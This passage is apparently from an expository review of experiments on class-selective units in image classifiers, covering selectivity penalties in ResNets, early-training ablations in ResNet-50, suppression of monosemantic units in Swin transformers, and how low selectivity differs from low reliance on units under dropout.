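ResNet18's accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60% at α = −1, and every tested value of α from −0.1 to −2.5 improved it. Beyond −3.5, where mean selectivity was about 0.10, accuracy fell further and further below the ordinary network's.

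Mean selectivity can be low even when a few units are very selective. For example, a mean of 0.12 could come from a tenth of the units having an index of 0.9 and the rest about 0.03. This is much less of a concern for the ResNet20 result, because with a mean of about 0.01, at most about 1% of the units could have an index of 1. The network still lost only about 2 points of accuracy, which is strong evidence that a network can classify CIFAR-10 images well with almost no class selectivity in its hidden units.

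Without a comparison with other regularizers, the improvement on Tiny ImageNet doesn't prove that selectivity itself was hurting ResNet18's performance. Many restrictions on a network reduce overfitting, and the two CIFAR-10 networks didn't improve.

Reducing selectivity was less harmful in early layers than in late ones. When Leavitt and Morcos applied the penalty only to the first three layers, ResNet18 became more accurate and ResNet20 changed little. When they applied it only to the last three, ResNet20 became less accurate, and ResNet18 gained less than half a point at α = −0.2 and had lost that gain by α = −0.4.

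### Training with more selectivity

Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy in all three networks, even at the lowest strength tested, α = 0.1. ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5. At a strength of 2, networks trained to be less selective were about 6 points more accurate than those trained to be more selective.

Leavitt and Morcos considered two simpler explanations for the loss of accuracy. One was that the network had effectively become smaller, because encouraging selectivity in ResNet20 left many units outputting zero for every image. To test this, they replaced the ReLUs with leaky ReLUs, which let through a fraction of each negative input. No units were stuck at zero any longer, but accuracy recovered only slightly.

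The accuracy losses also do not come from units that had a high index because they responded weakly to a few images and not at all to the rest. At α = 0.7, accuracy had already fallen by 5%, but most of ResNet20's units still responded to more than 80% of images.

### Whether selectivity moved to combinations of units

A network might satisfy the penalty and still remain selective by rotating its representation so that combinations of units carry the class signals, as in the earlier example of the cat and dog units. Leavitt and Morcos tested for this in two ways.

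The first test used canonical correlation analysis, which compares two layers while ignoring rotations and other reversible linear changes. If the penalty only rotated the representation, a penalized network should be as similar to an ordinary network as to another penalized one. Instead, penalized networks differed more from ordinary networks than from each other at every penalty strength in ResNet20 and at every strength except −0.1 in ResNet18. The penalty therefore did more than rotate the representation, but this test alone doesn't show that selectivity was lost.

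The second test searched for selective combinations directly:

1. Record a layer's activities on the validation images.
2. Search for a set of weighted combinations, as many as there are units and all at right angles to one another, with the highest possible average selectivity.
3. Shift each combination so that its lowest value is zero, because the index requires activities that are not negative.
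4. Compute the selectivity of these combinations on the test images.

The combinations were always more selective than the individual units, as expected from a search for the maximum. But their selectivity fell as the penalty became stronger, so the network had not simply shifted all its selectivity into combinations. The result is an estimate rather than an upper bound, as Leavitt and Morcos call it, because the search may miss the most selective set and excludes combinations that are not at right angles.

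The third step also helps to rule out another way around the penalty, which is to add a constant to a unit's activity. The earlier unit averages 8 for one class and 2 for the rest. Adding 100 to its activity on every image reduces its index from 0.6 to 6/210, or about 0.03, but the classes stay as far apart as before and the next layer can subtract the constant. Shifting the lowest value to zero removes any such constant. The penalty also reduced the units' precision, which adding a constant can't change because it doesn't affect the order of a unit's most activating images.

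In the last two convolutional layers, however, the selectivity of the best combinations hardly changed with the strength of the penalty. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that the penalty may have less effect there because these layers are close to the output layer, which has to be selective. Their results therefore don't show that a network can do without class-selective combinations just before its output.

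### Selective units early in training

If networks can manage with so little selectivity, it is unclear why they normally learn more. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, looked for an explanation in the first stages of training. They trained ResNet-50, which has four successive groups of layers, on ImageNet for 90 epochs and measured selectivity after each epoch.

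Selectivity rose sharply in all four groups during the first epoch, mostly within the first few thousand batches. In the first three groups, it fell over the next three to five epochs, then settled at roughly 0.2 to 0.4. In the last group, it stayed high, at about 0.7.

To see when selective units mattered, Ranadive and colleagues ablated units at different points in training, either in random order or starting with the most selective. They rescaled the accuracies to compare networks from early and late in training. In the first and third groups, removing selective units did more damage in the early epochs than later, while random removal did about the same damage throughout. The pattern was less clear in the second group.

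However, in these three groups, removing random units did more damage than removing selective ones at every epoch, although selective units mattered more early in training than later. In the last group, selective units mattered more than random ones throughout.

The team then applied the selectivity penalty to the first three groups at a strength of α = −20, starting either at the beginning of training or after five epochs. They trained five networks in each condition and compared them over the first 20 epochs:

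- Networks penalized from the beginning were significantly less accurate than ordinary networks. They had not caught up after 60 epochs with the penalty still on.
- Networks penalized from epoch 5 were almost as accurate as ordinary ones. Starting after just one epoch gave similar results, so the first epoch mattered most.
- A network penalized for only the first four epochs regained its normal accuracy by about epoch 20.

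Penalizing selectivity from the beginning of training made little difference at α = −1, which fits the 2020 finding that mild suppression does no harm. A stronger penalty of α = −5 lowered accuracy, and −10 and −20 lowered it much more. Encouraging selectivity during the first epochs also reduced accuracy.

Ranadive and colleagues concluded that early selectivity is critical to successful training. But the network that recovered reached normal accuracy even though the penalty had suppressed its selectivity during the supposedly critical period, so early selectivity may speed up learning without being essential to the final result.

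A penalty this strong might also disrupt early training for reasons unrelated to selectivity. With a mean selectivity of 0.3, it adds 20 × 0.3 = 6 to the loss. Guessing among 1,000 classes gives a classification loss of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. At the start, the network can therefore reduce its loss almost as much by eliminating selectivity as by learning the task. A comparison with an equally strong penalty on some other property would show whether the disruption is specific to selectivity.

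A random training batch of 256 images contains only about 226 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and nearly 200 of those have only one image in the batch. If the team computed the penalty from each batch, as Leavitt and Morcos did, the penalty would have discouraged strong responses to individual images as well as to classes.

Ranadive and colleagues tentatively suggested that selectivity appears so early because the network at first behaves almost like a single linear layer, so early layers might learn crude class signals that later layers pass on. Their evidence was that early and late layers represented images in very similar ways during the first epochs. In the smaller ResNet18 and ResNet34, selectivity rose early only in the last two groups of layers, but strongly suppressing it from the beginning still did more harm than suppressing it from epoch 5.

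### Evidence from image transformers

No study appears to have applied the class selectivity penalty to an image transformer, which now competes with convolutional networks. Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test in *Learning from Emergence*. They fine-tuned three sizes of Swin, an image transformer, on ImageNet and tried to suppress monosemantic units, which respond to only one feature.

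Their measure does not use class labels. It looks for a unit whose activity on the current input is far from its own average, relative to how much the unit usually varies. When the method finds one, it does two things:

1. It passes the unit's average activity to the next layer in place of the actual value, so the rest of the network has to manage without that unit's information.
2. It reverses the correction to the weights that feed the unit, so the unit should respond less strongly to similar inputs in future.

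The first step reduces the network's reliance on the unit, and the second makes the unit less specific. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler version with only the first step:

| Size of Swin | Ordinary fine-tuning | First step only | Both steps, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 million parameters | 80.9% | 81.0% | 81.1% |
| 50 million parameters | 83.2% | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| 88 million parameters | 85.1% | 84.6% | 85.2% |

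The full method improves scores by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. The statistical test gives p = 0.07 and uses three pairs of scores, one for each size, so the improvement could be due to chance.

If the gains are real, they may come partly from reducing reliance on unusual units, and not from making units less specific. That would be closer to what dropout does than to what the selectivity penalty does. In the two smaller networks, the first step alone achieved half or more of the gain, but the team found that this step had made units in the largest network slightly more specific.

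More recent studies have observed selective units in image transformers without changing how selective they become. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that in ViT-B-16, a standard image transformer, certain units at most layers contribute especially often to predictions for a particular class. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* covers vision models with up to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, units with a counterpart in other models became more selective but made up a smaller share of all units. The remaining units stayed less selective.

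*IRIS* (2026) tracks selectivity for the orientation of lines, not for classes, during the training of a large image transformer. Early layers became selective very early in training, while deep layers gradually lost their selectivity. This resembles the rise and fall in ResNet-50, but responding to a vertical edge is much simpler than responding to one class. None of these observations shows whether a transformer needs its selective units.

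### Low selectivity is not low dependence

Dropout penalizes the network's reliance on individual units, whereas the selectivity penalty depends on what those units respond to. If a unit responds only to cats and feeds a linear output, splitting its contribution between two copies halves the dropout penalty. The split does not lower the selectivity penalty, because both copies still have an index of 1. Doubling the unit's outgoing weight quadruples its dropout penalty but leaves its index at 1.

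A network can have low selectivity and still be fragile. Four units that are either on or off can form 16 patterns, enough to give each of ten classes its own. Some sets of ten patterns have each unit on for exactly five classes, which gives each unit a selectivity index of only 0.38. But if one unit is missing, the other three can form only eight patterns, so the layer can no longer tell all ten classes apart.

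A layer can also have highly selective units without relying on any single one. For example, a layer with 30 units could have three identical detectors for each of the ten classes. Every unit would have a selectivity index of 1, yet the layer could lose any two units without losing information about any class. Dropout could produce a layer like this, and the selectivity penalty would discourage it.

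Lowering class selectivity makes a network more robust to some disturbances to its inputs and less robust to others. In a follow-up study, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) used altered images to test networks that had been penalized for selectivity. On Tiny ImageNet pictures degraded by 15 kinds of corruption, a penalty of α = −2 raised ResNet18's average accuracy from 13.5% to 17%. But networks with lower selectivity were more vulnerable to small image changes designed to fool them. The contrast resembles the one between random and targeted removal of units, although these tests altered the images and left all units in place.

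If dropout makes units less selective, that alone is no reason to expect lower accuracy. The 2% fall in accuracy with channel dropout in AlexNet, for example, need not have come from the loss of concept detectors. The damage from encouraging selectivity also does not mean that extra local codes under heavy dropout are harmful. The penalty that encouraged selectivity raised the average selectivity of every hidden layer, whereas local codes were usually a small minority of units in the experiments by Gale and colleagues.

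The penalty experiments don't show whether dropout changes selectivity or whether less selective networks can withstand losing more units. Leavitt and Morcos discussed dropout only as an indirect way to alter selectivity and did not report cumulative ablation curves for their penalized networks.

No published study appears to have combined the selectivity penalty with dropout. Researchers could train networks with neither, either one or both, then ablate units in each network. If dropout still protected a network against ablation when its units had almost no class selectivity, the protection could not depend on backup copies of class-selective units. If the protection disappeared, such copies would probably be an important part of how dropout works.
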